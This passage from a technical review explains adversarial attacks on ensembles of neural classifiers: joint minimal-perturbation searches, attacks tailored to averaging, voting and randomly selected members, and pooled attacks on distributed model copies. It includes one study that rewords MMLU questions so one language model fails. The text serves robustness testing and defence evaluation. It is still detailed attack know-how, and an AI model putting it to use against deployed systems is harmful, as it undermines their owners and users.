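The paper prints (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ instead, which is the formula for a system with at least as many equations as unknowns. For six models and images of 150,528 values, WᵀW has 150,528 rows but rank at most 6, so it has no inverse. WWᵀ is 6 by 6 and easy to invert. The paper's formula for the directions also has the wrong sign, so they point away from the target class. Anyone programming the method from the text has to correct both errors. *Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples*, by the same researchers, has the right sign.

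The complete search works as follows.

1. Start at the original input.
2. For each acceptable pattern, linearise every model at the current point and compute a step with MAX, AVG or PINV.
3. Keep the shortest of these steps.
4. If it is longer than a fixed cap η, shorten it to η without changing its direction.
5. Take the step, and stop if the models' predictions now match an acceptable pattern. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

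The cap keeps each step within the range where linearisation is reliable. In the experiments, a smaller cap gave smaller perturbations but took more rounds. Adding the cap also improved on DeepFool in attacks on single networks, clearly for NASNetMobile and slightly for the other five.

To compare the three steps, suppose model 1 has direction u₁ = (1, 0) and gap 1, and model 2 has direction u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and gap 2. The last two columns show how far each first step moves towards each boundary.

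| Method | First step | Length | Towards model 1 (needs 1) | Towards model 2 (needs 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | (1.20, 1.60) | 2.000 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| AVG | (1.62, 1.18) | 2.000 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| PINV | (1.00, 1.75) | 2.016 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

MAX finds the optimum here because any perturbation that reaches model 2's boundary has a length of at least 2, and the shortest one also crosses model 1's boundary.

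PINV takes a slightly longer step because it must end exactly at model 1's boundary, although going past it would do no harm. Its step is a combination of the two directions, −0.31 u₁ + 2.19 u₂, and the negative weight on u₁ keeps it from passing that boundary. If all the weights are zero or positive, the PINV step is the exact solution of the quadratic programme, so a tester can check for this with very little computation by looking at the signs of the weights.

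AVG falls just short of fooling model 2. In the next round, it leaves out model 1 and covers the remaining 0.09 with a step along u₂. The total perturbation is then (1.67, 1.25), and its length, 2.085, is about 4% above the minimum.

### What it costs when the directions disagree

The example is easy because the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. When the directions agree less, the joint perturbation is longer, and a simple formula gives the increase if both gaps are equal.

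Let both gaps be d, and let c be the cosine of the angle between u₁ and u₂. This is the gradient alignment, measured on the gradients of the score differences that the attack uses. By symmetry, the shortest perturbation favours neither model, so r = t(u₁ + u₂) for some number t. Its progress towards each boundary is t(1 + c), which must equal d, so t = d / (1 + c). The squared length of u₁ + u₂ is 2 + 2c. The length of r is therefore

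‖r‖ = d √(2 / (1 + c))

If the two directions are the same, c is 1 and the second model adds nothing to the joint distance. If they are at right angles, c is 0 and the joint distance is 1.41d. At c = −0.6, moving straight towards one boundary moves the input away from the other, and the joint distance rises to 2.24d. At c = −1, no perturbation reaches both boundaries.

The same argument works for m models if every pair has alignment c. The perturbation's length becomes d √(m / (1 + (m − 1)c)), which gives the following multiples of d.

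| Alignment c | 2 models | 6 models | 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.45 | 6.32 |
| −0.6 | 2.24 | – | – |

The dashes mark impossible cases, since six directions cannot all point that far away from each other. For positive c, the joint distance never exceeds d/√c, however many models there are. Fooling forty models with an alignment of 0.5 takes a perturbation only about a fifth longer than fooling two. Adding models therefore makes little difference unless their gradients also differ, which is why some defences train ensembles for low alignment.

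Disagreement also slows the search. With two equal gaps and c = −0.6, PINV reaches both boundaries in one step. MAX first closes model 1's gap, which raises model 2's from d to 1.6d. Closing model 2's gap then reopens a gap of 0.96d for model 1, and so on. MAX ends up at the right point, but needs eleven steps to bring the remaining gap below 1% of d, while AVG needs eight.

These figures hold only if both boundaries are flat along the whole perturbation. Low alignment makes the perturbation longer, so the formula is least reliable where it predicts the most protection.

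Curvature can make a joint attack possible even when the formula rules one out. Suppose the input is at the origin of a plane with coordinates a and b. Classifier A errs wherever a ≥ 1, and classifier B errs wherever a ≤ −1 or b ≥ 3. The nearest boundaries lie in opposite directions, so c = −1 and, according to the formula, no joint attack exists. But the point (1, 3), at a distance of 3.16, fools both classifiers.

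None of the three steps would find that point. MAX jumps back and forth between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) forever. AVG adds two opposite directions and gets zero, so it has no direction to follow. WWᵀ has no inverse in this case, and using the pseudoinverse instead gives a step of length zero. Two directions are unlikely to be exactly opposite across thousands of pixel values, but a tester who sees the search cycling should restart it from a slightly shifted input before concluding that no joint perturbation exists.

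### Results on ImageNet networks

Megyeri and colleagues ran the search on six publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. Their mobile set contains three small networks of different designs, MobileNetV2, MobileNet and NASNetMobile, with 3.5 to 5.3 million parameters each. The dense set contains three versions of DenseNet, with 8.1 to 20.2 million parameters each. A larger set combines all six. They drew 100 random images from the training data and kept those that every network in a set classified correctly, which left 53 for the mobile set, 74 for the dense set and 52 for all six networks.

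They tried four target patterns on each set. The consistent pattern accepts any wrong class as long as all the networks return the same one. In each round, the search considers the ten wrong classes that the networks jointly rank highest and takes the shortest step, so the attack is untargeted. The random pattern gives each network its own randomly chosen class. The reverse pattern requires all the networks to return the class they jointly rank lowest for the image.

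The diverse pattern is meant to make the task as hard as possible. The researchers took the ten lowest-ranked classes, computed a DeepFool direction towards each one for every network, and then chose one class per network to minimize the average cosine between the directions. They checked every combination, which meant a million for six networks. This pattern should need especially long perturbations according to the joint-distance formula, but it was not consistently harder than the reverse pattern, perhaps because the directions change as the search moves away from the original image.

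Every attack succeeded, for all sets, patterns and types of step. The average perturbations were between 0.08 and 0.20 for single networks and mostly between 0.25 and 1.75 for sets, measured by the L2 norm divided by √d with pixels scaled from 0 to 255. In the undivided L2 norm with pixels from 0 to 1, these ranges are about 0.12 to 0.30 and 0.4 to 2.7. Fooling a set took larger changes than fooling one network, but the average change per value was below 1% of the pixel range. The researchers describe all the perturbations as imperceptible.

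The consistent pattern needed the smallest perturbations. It also needed the fewest rounds, shown here as averages with a cap of η = 10.

| Model set | MAX | AVG | PINV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile (3 networks) | 25.9 | 16.9 | 14.9 |
| Dense (3 networks) | 25.9 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| All (6 networks) | 57.9 | 26.9 | 24.6 |

An untargeted attack on a single network took 6.5 to 9.2 rounds. Megyeri and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds appears proportional to the number of models. This fits MAX, which works on one model at a time, but the other two methods needed only 1.6 to 1.7 times as many rounds for six networks as for three. The cap of 10 units per round also inflates the counts. A perturbation of 0.20 on the researchers' scale has an undivided length of about 78, so it takes at least eight rounds, however easy the search is.

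Each round also takes more computation for a set. The researchers count one forward and one backward pass for every network and every pattern. With six networks and ten candidate classes, that is 120 passes per round, or roughly 7,000 per image for MAX and 3,000 for PINV. Much of this work can run in parallel.

On the mobile set, PINV gave the largest perturbations, though by a surprisingly small margin. PINV is also the quickest, so a tester could use it to establish that an attack exists and then run MAX and AVG to look for a smaller perturbation.

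The researchers were surprised that the mobile set needed larger perturbations than the dense set. They had expected similar networks to be harder to fool together, because few inputs would make similar networks each return a different, unrelated class. This reasoning applies to the random and diverse patterns. For the consistent and reverse patterns, where every network must return the same class, similarity should help the attacker because the networks' perturbation directions are more likely to agree.

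The images may also have affected the comparison. All six networks could be tested on 52 shared images. The mobile set's 53 images include only one more, which a DenseNet got wrong, while the dense set's 74 include 22 more, each of which at least one mobile network got wrong. These 22 images are probably more ambiguous and closer to the DenseNets' boundaries too, which would lower the dense set's average. Comparing the two sets on the 52 shared images would have removed this problem. However, the mobile networks were individually easier to fool, so their larger joint perturbations suggest that different designs add some protection.

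The attack succeeded on all 52 images, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. The conditions also favoured the attack, since none of the networks had any defence, the search had full access to all of them, and the perturbations had no size limit.

### Searching within a size limit

Many testers need to know whether a perturbation below a given size can fool every model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, give each model a loss that falls as the model gets closer to misclassifying the input, and look for the perturbation that minimises the largest of these losses. They alternate between adjusting the perturbation slightly to reduce a weighted sum of the losses and shifting a little weight towards the models it does not yet fool.

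Without a penalty, this procedure puts all the weight on the hardest model, much as MAX does, which makes it unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality. If the penalty is very large, the search minimises the plain average. A tester can also see from the final weights which model was the hardest to fool. On CIFAR-10, the method improved on equal weighting by 9% to 35% on average across three tasks, one of which was fooling several models at once.

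For linear classifiers with two classes, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* gives a stronger guarantee. Its loss for each classifier falls to zero at the decision boundary and stays there, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing one classifier further into error. Every local minimum of the summed losses is also a global minimum. If some perturbation within the limit fools every classifier, gradient descent on the sum therefore gets arbitrarily close to one that does. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, although the researchers found that the method worked well on them in practice.

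A search on neural networks can miss a joint perturbation that exists. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) uses formal verification to check two networks at a time. It joins them into one larger network that feeds the same input to both, then uses a verification program to check whether any input within an L-infinity limit makes both return a wrong class. The program either produces such an input or proves that none exists.

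The drawback is that the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the combined network. Amir and colleagues therefore checked pairs, using networks that classify digits and items of clothing. If no perturbation within the limit fools both networks in a pair, none can fool a larger set that contains them. But even if every pair among three networks can be fooled, there may be no single input that fools all three.

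### Fooling some models and sparing others

An attacker who wants one product to fail while its competitors keep working must also constrain the competitors' predictions. Moving the input across the target model's decision boundary usually changes the competitors' scores, and may move the input across their boundaries too.

Suppose A's boundary is at distance d and B's at distance s, both are flat, and the directions towards them have cosine c. The direct route to A's boundary covers a distance of c × d towards B's. If this is no more than s, sparing B costs nothing. Otherwise the perturbation has to bend away from B, and its length becomes

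√((d² + s² − 2cds) / (1 − c²))

With d = 1 and s = 0.5, sparing B does not lengthen the perturbation up to an alignment of 0.5. The perturbation must be 36% longer at an alignment of 0.9 and 3.6 times as long at 0.99.

An attack on one model usually harms others too, unless it is designed not to. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, altered the wording of 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to make one of three language models fail while the other two stayed correct. Standard text attacks lowered the accuracy of all three models by similar amounts, with average differences between the target and the others rarely above 5 percentage points. To make the attacks selective, the researchers added a rule that rejects any edit unless the target model answers wrongly and the others answer correctly.

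*Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples* adds a similar requirement to the linearised search. In every round, Megyeri and colleagues compute one MAX step towards fooling the targeted models and another towards correcting any protected model that has started to err, then take the longer step. Protected models may therefore err during the search, as long as they are correct at the end.

The researchers tested this on four sets of eight networks, three trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The networks in each set differed only in the strength of their regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights during training. The search targeted each network in turn while protecting the other seven, and then all eight together. It succeeded on every image in three of the sets, which had between 4,335 and 9,443 usable images each. In the remaining set, of very small MNIST networks, it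 failed on 0.2% to 3.5% of 7,860 images, depending on the target. These samples are much larger than those in the ImageNet experiment, but the networks are simpler.

The perturbations were about as large as those for a single network. This surprised the researchers, who had expected such similar networks to be hard to separate. Under the flat-boundary formula, perturbations this small mean that the protected boundaries were far enough away or that the networks' gradients were less aligned than their shared design suggests.

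Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, found the same for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They took four such MNIST classifiers and 25 images of the digit 0. For each image and each of the 15 non-empty subsets of the classifiers, they searched for a perturbation that made every classifier in the subset return 9 while the rest still returned 0. They adapted two methods, Carlini-Wagner and the fast gradient sign method, to reduce the total difference between the classifiers' outputs and the desired ones. Both succeeded in all 375 cases. The fast gradient sign method also succeeded for all 15 subsets when each targeted classifier had to return its own randomly chosen wrong class.

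On average, the perturbations became smaller as the number of fooled classifiers rose from one to four. Khan and colleagues find this counter-intuitive because they expect an optimal perturbation to grow with the number of classifiers it targets, and they suggest that their searches were far from optimal. They may be right, but optimal searches could also produce this result. Each perturbation must satisfy a constraint for all four classifiers, whether they are fooled or spared, so moving a classifier from the spared group to the fooled group changes its constraint without adding one.

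When classifiers are very similar, fooling only one of them can take a larger perturbation than fooling them all. For example, two classifiers might have flat boundaries at distances 0.8 and 1.2, with an alignment of 0.98. Fooling only the nearer one takes a perturbation of 0.8 and fooling only the farther one takes 2.24, an average of 1.52. Fooling both takes 1.2.

Khan and colleagues also showed the altered images to a fifth classifier that was not used in the search. Its confidence in the correct digit fell as more of the other four misclassified them, even though the perturbations got smaller. The researchers measured only confidence, on 25 images of a single digit, so the result does not give a replication rate. But it fits the idea that an input that fools several classifiers is more likely to exploit weaknesses they share with one outside the pool.

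## Adapting the search to averaging, voting and random selection

An attacker rarely has to fool every member of an ensemble. A search designed for the wrong combining rule can make the ensemble look more robust than it is.

### Averaging raw scores

An ensemble that averages its members' raw scores is simply another classifier, so DeepFool and the later searches work on it unchanged. Suppose each member's score difference has a gradient of length 1. If ḡ is the mean of the gaps and ū is the mean of the directions, the shortest perturbation that brings the ensemble's linearised margin to zero is

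r = ḡ ū / ‖ū‖²

The two models in the earlier example had directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and gaps 1 and 2. Their mean gap is 1.5 and their mean direction is (0.8, 0.4), so r = (1.5, 0.75), with a length of about 1.68. This perturbation moves the input 0.5 past the first model's boundary and leaves it 0.5 short of the second's. The second model still classifies the input correctly, but the first model's error offsets this in the average. Fooling both models took a perturbation of length 2.00, so a tester who used that search on an averaging ensemble would overstate the distance by 19%.

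The average also depends on the scale of each member's scores. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by ten does not change its predictions but gives the model ten times the influence. If the second model's scores are ten times larger, the distance to the ensemble's boundary rises to 1.98, close to the 2.00 needed for that model alone. If the first model's scores are ten times larger, the distance falls to 1.13. A member with much larger scores can therefore decide the ensemble's answer even when all the others disagree. In *MORA* (2022), Yu, Gao and Xu showed that their attack could fool ensembles of eight networks that average raw scores while most of the eight still answered correctly.

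### Averaging probabilities

Many ensembles apply a softmax to each member's scores and average the resulting probabilities. This limits how much one member can contribute. Suppose member A puts "stop" 12 points ahead of "give way", while B and C each put it 2 points behind. The average raw score favours "stop" by 2.7 points. The three probabilities for "stop" are about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so the probability average returns "give way". With all the signs reversed, the raw-score average is wrong and the probability average is right. (With only two members and two classes, the two averages always agree.)

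More confident members still have more influence. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) suggests this may be why an ensemble can be more robust than any of its members, if each network is more confident on the images where it is robust. In its experiments, four adversarially trained networks had accuracies between 23.7% and 43.9% when attacked individually, while their ensemble kept 49.7%. Removing the softmax lowered the ensemble's accuracy only to 48.7%, but this doesn't show whether the explanation is right, because raw scores also reflect confidence.

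The softmax also weakens the gradients, as it does with a single classifier. Suppose two members with perpendicular gradients favour the correct class by 10 and 4 points, and each lead shrinks by 1 point per unit of distance along its own direction. The ensemble's boundary is 9.9 units away, but linearising the averaged probabilities gives a first step of about 56 units. The step is almost entirely in the second member's direction, because the first member is so confident that its gradient after the softmax is less than 0.3% as large as the second's.

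An attacker can instead linearise the logarithm of the ratio between the two averaged probabilities. This leaves the boundary unchanged and shrinks the first step to 4.8 units. But it helps only at the start, because the second member soon misclassifies the input with high confidence and its gradient fades too. By then, the search has barely moved the first member.

A tester can counter gradient masking by running one search through the averaged probabilities and another through the averaged raw scores, then checking every result under the rule the ensemble uses. If the raw-score search fools a probability-averaging ensemble more often than the probability search does, gradient masking is hindering the probability search.

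### Voting

Adding a third model with direction (0, 1) and gap 1.2 to the two above shows how voting differs from averaging. The table gives the shortest perturbation for each goal when all boundaries are flat.

| Goal | Perturbation | Length | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Majority vote | (1.00, 1.20) | 1.56 | 1 and 3 |
| Average raw score | (1.16, 1.30) | 1.74 | 1 and 3 |
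| All three models | (1.20, 1.60) | 2.00 | 1, 2 and 3 |

With two classes, the shortest perturbation that fools a vote is the shortest one that fools every model in some majority. The attacker searches for the shortest joint perturbation for each possible majority and keeps the best result. An ensemble of three models has three smallest majorities, but an ensemble of nine has 126, one of 21 has 352,716 and one of 40 has about 131 billion.

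Individual distances can rule out many of these majorities. A perturbation that fools a group of models must be at least as long as the distance to the farthest boundary in the group. Once the attacker has found the perturbation of length 1.56, they can ignore every majority that includes model 2, whose boundary is 2.00 away, which leaves no others to check in this example. In practice, the individual distances come from searches that return upper bounds, so this pruning may occasionally discard the best majority.

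Choosing the nearest models can lead to a much larger perturbation than necessary. Suppose two models are both at distance 1 and their directions have a cosine of −0.8. Fooling both takes a perturbation of 3.16. If a third model is at distance 1.5 and its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with that of the first, fooling the first and third takes a perturbation of only 1.51.

One cruder shortcut is to attack only the weakest member, but this can't win a vote among three or more models unless the perturbation also fools others. Another is to add up the perturbations that fool each member separately. For the three models in the table, the sum is (2.20, 2.80), which fools them all but has a length of 3.56, more than twice the length needed to win the vote. The separate perturbations can also cancel out when the members' directions oppose each other.

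With more than two classes, counting the members that err is not enough, because the class with the most votes usually wins. If five members classify a stop sign, two votes for "stop" win when the other three go to three different wrong signs, but a single vote for "stop" loses to two for "give way" even if the remaining two members choose other signs. The attacker therefore needs one wrong class to overtake the correct one, and has to repeat the search for every plausible wrong class.

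A vote has no useful gradient because it doesn't change until some member changes its answer. Yu and colleagues instead divide each member's scores by 0.1 and apply a softmax, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1. This approximates a vote well but makes the gradients vanish sooner. A lead of 1 point becomes a lead of 10, and the gradient falls to about a four-hundredth of what it would be without the division.

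Testers can often spot a poor attack on a vote by looking at each member's prediction. If a perturbation fools all nine members of an ensemble, it is probably larger than necessary, because a smaller one may fool five, which is a majority. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reports the ensemble's accuracy along with how often its adversarial examples fool each member and all members at once, which would make this problem visible.

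### Reweighting the members during the search

Since no attacker can try all 131 billion majorities, practical attacks follow a single search path and change each member's weight along the way. *EnsembleFool* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) averages the members' raw scores, weighting each member by the probability it still gives to the correct class. A member the attack has already fooled therefore counts for little in the next step. A simpler version gives weight 1 to fooled members and a fixed higher weight to the rest.

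They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images and six networks, changing pixel values by at most 16 out of 255 in ten steps. When the search used all six networks, it fooled the hardest one on 99.5% of images, compared with 96.1% under equal weights. In a second test, they searched on five networks and tried the results on the sixth. Success rose from 77.5% to 81.9% on one normally trained network, but only from 20.7% to 21.2% on the most resistant of the adversarially trained ones. The weight used in the simpler version made little difference, with held-out success rates staying within two percentage points of each other for all values from 1 to 7.

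EnsembleFool is designed to fool every member, and Peng and colleagues did not test it on a vote. Its weights favour the members that are hardest to fool, but an attacker facing a vote should usually ignore those members. In the three-model example, EnsembleFool would concentrate on model 2, the only model that the smallest successful attack on the vote does not target. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) chooses the weights by reinforcement learning, also to fool models outside the set.

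MORA, the model-reweighing attack of Yu and colleagues, takes the combining rule into account. At each step, it weights the members by how easy they are to attack, estimated from how strongly the ensemble's output responds to changes in each member's output. It also uses features of strong single-model attacks, such as momentum and trying several target classes.

Yu and colleagues used MORA against several defences that train the members to have different weaknesses. Tests with existing attacks had overestimated the robustness of all of these defences, by varying amounts. MORA cut the accuracy of most of the ensembles to 0% or close to it when it could change each pixel value by up to 0.02 on CIFAR-10, or 0.01 on CIFAR-100, on a scale from 0 to 1. It succeeded more often than the other attacks whether the ensembles averaged probabilities, averaged raw scores or took a vote, and it sometimes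 needed orders of magnitude fewer steps.

The researchers give two reasons for the earlier overestimates. Softmax averaging can hide useful gradients, and training for diversity makes the members' gradients cancel when an attack adds them up. They also found that attacking the ensemble's overall loss can fool most members and still leave the combined answer correct, which is the opposite of the dominant-member problem. A tester who sees this should consider that the attack may be weak before concluding that the defence works.

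### Random selection as a game

If an ensemble picks member i at random with probability αᵢ, the expected success of a perturbation r is the total probability of the members it fools:

S(r) = Σ αᵢ · [member i errs at x + r]

The square bracket equals 1 if the member errs and 0 otherwise. In the three-model example with equal probabilities, a single attempt succeeds with probability 1/3 at perturbation length 1.00, 2/3 at 1.56, and 1 at 2.00. If the ensemble draws a new member for each submission, an attacker who can submit the same input five times has an 87% chance of at least one success at length 1.00.

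If the defender's probabilities are fixed and the attacker knows them, one well-chosen perturbation is as good as any random mixture of perturbations. This changes if the defender can choose the probabilities in response to the attack. Perdomo and Singer treat this problem as a zero-sum game in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*. The defender chooses a distribution over classifiers, and the attacker chooses a distribution over perturbations within a size limit. The expected error is the attacker's gain and the defender's loss.

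Suppose the attacker has two perturbations, each fooling a different one of two classifiers, and no perturbation fools both. If the attacker always uses the same perturbation, the defender can pick the classifier it doesn't fool. If the attacker chooses between the two perturbations with equal probability, the attack succeeds half the time whichever classifier the defender picks. The defender can likewise limit the attacker's success rate to one half by picking each classifier with equal probability. When both sides do this, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

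For larger sets, Perdomo and Singer use a procedure called multiplicative weights:

1. Give every classifier the same weight.
2. Find the perturbation with the highest expected success under the current weights.
3. Reduce the weight of every classifier that it fools, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then attack with a random choice from all the perturbations found.

In the two-classifier example, the search first fools one classifier. If step 3 halves the weight of a fooled classifier, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3, so the next perturbation fools the other classifier and the weights return to 1/2 each. The search keeps alternating between the two, which produces the equal mixture. With n classifiers, the number of rounds needed to come within δ of the equilibrium grows in proportion to (ln n)/δ². Step 2 is the difficult part because finding the best achievable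 combination is NP-hard.

Perdomo and Singer warn that attacking the average of the classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective in this game. A later evaluation of a real defence took the same shortcut and produced misleading results.

### Why averaged gradients overrate random ensembles

The usual attack within a size limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes small steps that increase the classifier's loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. Adaptive PGD applies this to a random ensemble by increasing the expected loss over all members. (It is unrelated to the single-model attack APGD, which appears in the benchmarks.)

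Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, show that with linear classifiers, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so each attack step is the same as an ordinary PGD step against a single auxiliary classifier. That classifier may not belong to the ensemble, and moving towards its boundary may not fool any member.

For example, let two equally likely members have perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with gap 1, and let the size limit be 1.2. The perturbation (1.2, 0) fools the first member, so the attacker can succeed half the time. But if scores change by 1 point per unit of distance, the expected cross-entropy loss is 0.56 there and 0.62 at (0.85, 0.85). Adaptive PGD maximises this loss, so it moves towards the second point, where neither member errs. A tester would report 100% accuracy when the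 true figure is 50%, and a better optimiser would give the same wrong result.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, considers the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be selected. It linearises each one and finds the direction to its nearest boundary, as DeepFool does. It adds enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool the member, if its boundary is within reach, and rescales the result to the permitted length. It keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. On neural networks, it makes many passes with short steps. With two classes and linear members that all start out correct, ARC is certain to fool at least one member if any perturbation within the limit can.

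Boosted adversarial training, a defence from 2020, pairs an adversarially trained network with a second one trained on the first network's adversarial examples, then picks between them at random. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, a pair of ResNet-20 networks kept 61.1% accuracy under adaptive PGD but only 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone kept 45.7% under PGD, so adding the second made the system weaker. Results were similar for four other architectures, with accuracy 14 to 15 percentage points lower under ARC than under adaptive PGD. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, accuracy was 35.9% under adaptive PGD and 19.5% under ARC.

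A simple calculation could have shown that the original figure of 61% accuracy was too high for the best attack. The best pairs picked the first network about 90% of the time, and an attacker who ignores the second network can reduce the first network's accuracy to 45.7%. Even if the second network were always right, the pair's expected accuracy would be at most about 0.9 × 45.7% + 10%, or 51%. The results for all five architectures fail the same check at this limit. Anyone testing a random ensemble can run this check after attacking each member separately.

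Another warning sign was that random starts and restarts made the attack weaker. Adding a random starting point to adaptive PGD raised the measured accuracy from 61.1% to 62.8%, and ten restarts raised it to 63.0%. Restarts normally lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged. Here, they helped the search find points with a higher expected loss, where fewer members misclassified the input.

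Whether an attack averages raw scores or probabilities also matters for random ensembles. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) examined the same defence and attributed its apparent strength to testing with an attack that averaged raw scores, though Dbouk and Shanbhag describe that attack as averaging losses. Averaging probabilities lowered the measured accuracy from 60.7% to 37.4%, below the 45.1% of a single adversarially trained network. A follow-up by Dbouk and Shanbhag, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), calls the attack that averages probabilities APGD-S and also says it broke the defence.

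Probability averaging has no guarantee either. In the example with perpendicular directions, the average probability of error is 0.46 at the point where neither member errs and 0.41 at the point where one does.

### Adding fooled members one at a time

ARC's guarantee is weak for a large ensemble. If ten members are equally likely to be selected, fooling one of them gives a success rate of only 10%. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2023) proposes a stronger requirement, that the attack be maximal. An attack is maximal if no perturbation within the limit could fool all the members that the attack fools, plus at least one more.

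The lattice climber attack (LCA) builds a group of classifiers that a single perturbation can fool, starting with the member most likely to be selected and adding the others in decreasing order of probability. After each addition, it runs PGD on a loss that counts only the group members that still classify the input correctly. LCA keeps the new member if the search fools the whole group. Otherwise, it removes that member and returns to the previous perturbation.

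For linear classifiers with two classes, LCA is maximal if the inner search runs long enough with suitable steps. It is also optimal for two members, but not always for more. Suppose A is selected with probability 0.4 and B and C with probability 0.3 each, and the attacker can fool either A alone or B and C together. LCA begins with A, can't add B or C, and stops at an expected success of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Running it again in a different order would find the better group.

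The same guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because the inner search may miss a perturbation that fools the whole group. For them, LCA accepts any perturbation that improves the expected success and recomputes the group from the members that perturbation fools.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the three attacks on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255. DVERGE and GAL are methods of training ensemble members to have different weaknesses. The figures show expected accuracy in percent, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

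| Ensemble | Adaptive PGD | ARC | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 independently trained networks | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE, 3 networks | 33.3 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| DVERGE, 5 networks | 31.3 | 26.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE, 8 networks | 25.2 | 33.6 | 2.6 |
| GAL, 3 networks | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 8 networks | 4.2 | 19.0 | 0.1 |

Adaptive PGD works well on the independently trained networks because one perturbation can fool all of them. ARC gets worse as the ensemble grows, and on the eight GAL networks it is much weaker than adaptive PGD. Measured with ARC, DVERGE's robustness more than doubles from three to eight members, but almost none of it remains under LCA. For three DVERGE networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 14.9% under ARC, close to the figure here, and 43.4% under adaptive PGD, ten points higher than here.

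LCA was also the strongest of the three under an L2 limit of 0.5, but accuracy under attack stayed higher there: 9.0% for three DVERGE networks, 17.2% for five and 29.0% for eight. Larger ensembles may be harder to fool under this limit, or LCA may more often miss perturbations that would fool them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that the number of members strongly affects the attack's performance. To investigate, a tester can change the order of the members, give the inner search more steps, and keep the best perturbation that any of the three attacks finds for each image. If these changes lower the accuracy further, the original attack was missing perturbations that work.

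## Making distributed copies resist pooling

A seller can easily make copies by adding a different attractor to one trained classifier, always with the same weight. This works fairly well against a buyer with one copy, but a search that pools the outputs of several copies succeeds more often with each copy added. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this increase in *Adaptive Attractors*, the 2023 follow-up to their work on distributed copies. Their defence holds the success rate near 15% against the main attack they tested, but a different kind of attack would probably defeat it.

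### Two models of collusion

The first of their two models describes an attack's effectiveness against buyer i's copy as a weighted sum:

Cᵢ = ηO + (1 − η)Rᵢ

O reflects the original classifier and is the same for all copies, while Rᵢ is specific to copy i. Both are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the constant η sets how much the copies have in common. The attack fools copy i if Cᵢ exceeds a threshold t. The success rate of a pool of n copies is the probability that an attack fools the victim's copy, given that it fools all n copies in the pool.

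The success rate has an exact formula when η = 1/2 and t = 0. In that case, the attack fools copy i when Rᵢ is greater than −O. It fools all n copies when −O is the smallest of n + 1 independent numbers with the same distribution, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The probability that it fools the victim's copy as well as those n copies is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives a success rate of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 67% for one copy, 75% for two, 90% for eight and 98% for forty.

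These rates are high because the copies share so much. Zhang and colleagues instead chose values that matched the measured success rate for one copy. The simulated rate was much higher than the measured one for small pools and seemed to level off below 20%. Beyond 17 copies, it was hard to find any attack in the simulation that fooled them all. They took the levelling off as a sign that a better way of altering copies could keep the success rate down. But the rate in the model has no ceiling below 100%. It keeps rising, however slowly, because every further copy that an attack fools makes a large O more likely, and O has no upper limit.

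The second model treats errors as regions of the input space. Every copy inherits the original's error regions, and each attractor adds private ones. The attacker picks a point that lies in an error region of every copy in the pool. If the point is in an inherited region, it fools every copy, including the victim. Otherwise, it fools the victim only if it happens to lie in one of the victim's private regions.

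Suppose an image has 10,000 possible perturbations. Ten fool every copy, and each copy is also fooled by 300 random others.

| Copies held | Perturbations that fool them all | Of these, also fool the victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 19 | 6% |
| 2 | 19 | 10.3 | 54% |
| 3 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 97% |

An attacker with one copy mostly finds private errors, only 3% of which affect any other given copy. Each additional copy lets the attacker rule out about 97% of the remaining private errors, but none of the ten inherited ones.

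Zhang and colleagues simulated this model with spheres of random position and size. It approximated the results of their pooled attack on copies with fixed attractors, where the success rate grew linearly with the number of copies. The small version above rises much faster. Private errors that are independent and evenly scattered can't produce a slow, steady rise from a low start, because each new copy removes nearly all of them. The researchers don't report the number of spheres or dimensions, so it is hard to tell what slowed the rise in their simulation. Real searches also don't sample evenly from the errors that copies share, since the attractors pull them towards private ones. The match supports the idea of inherited and private errors, but I would not use it to predict the success of larger pools.

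### What pooling changes

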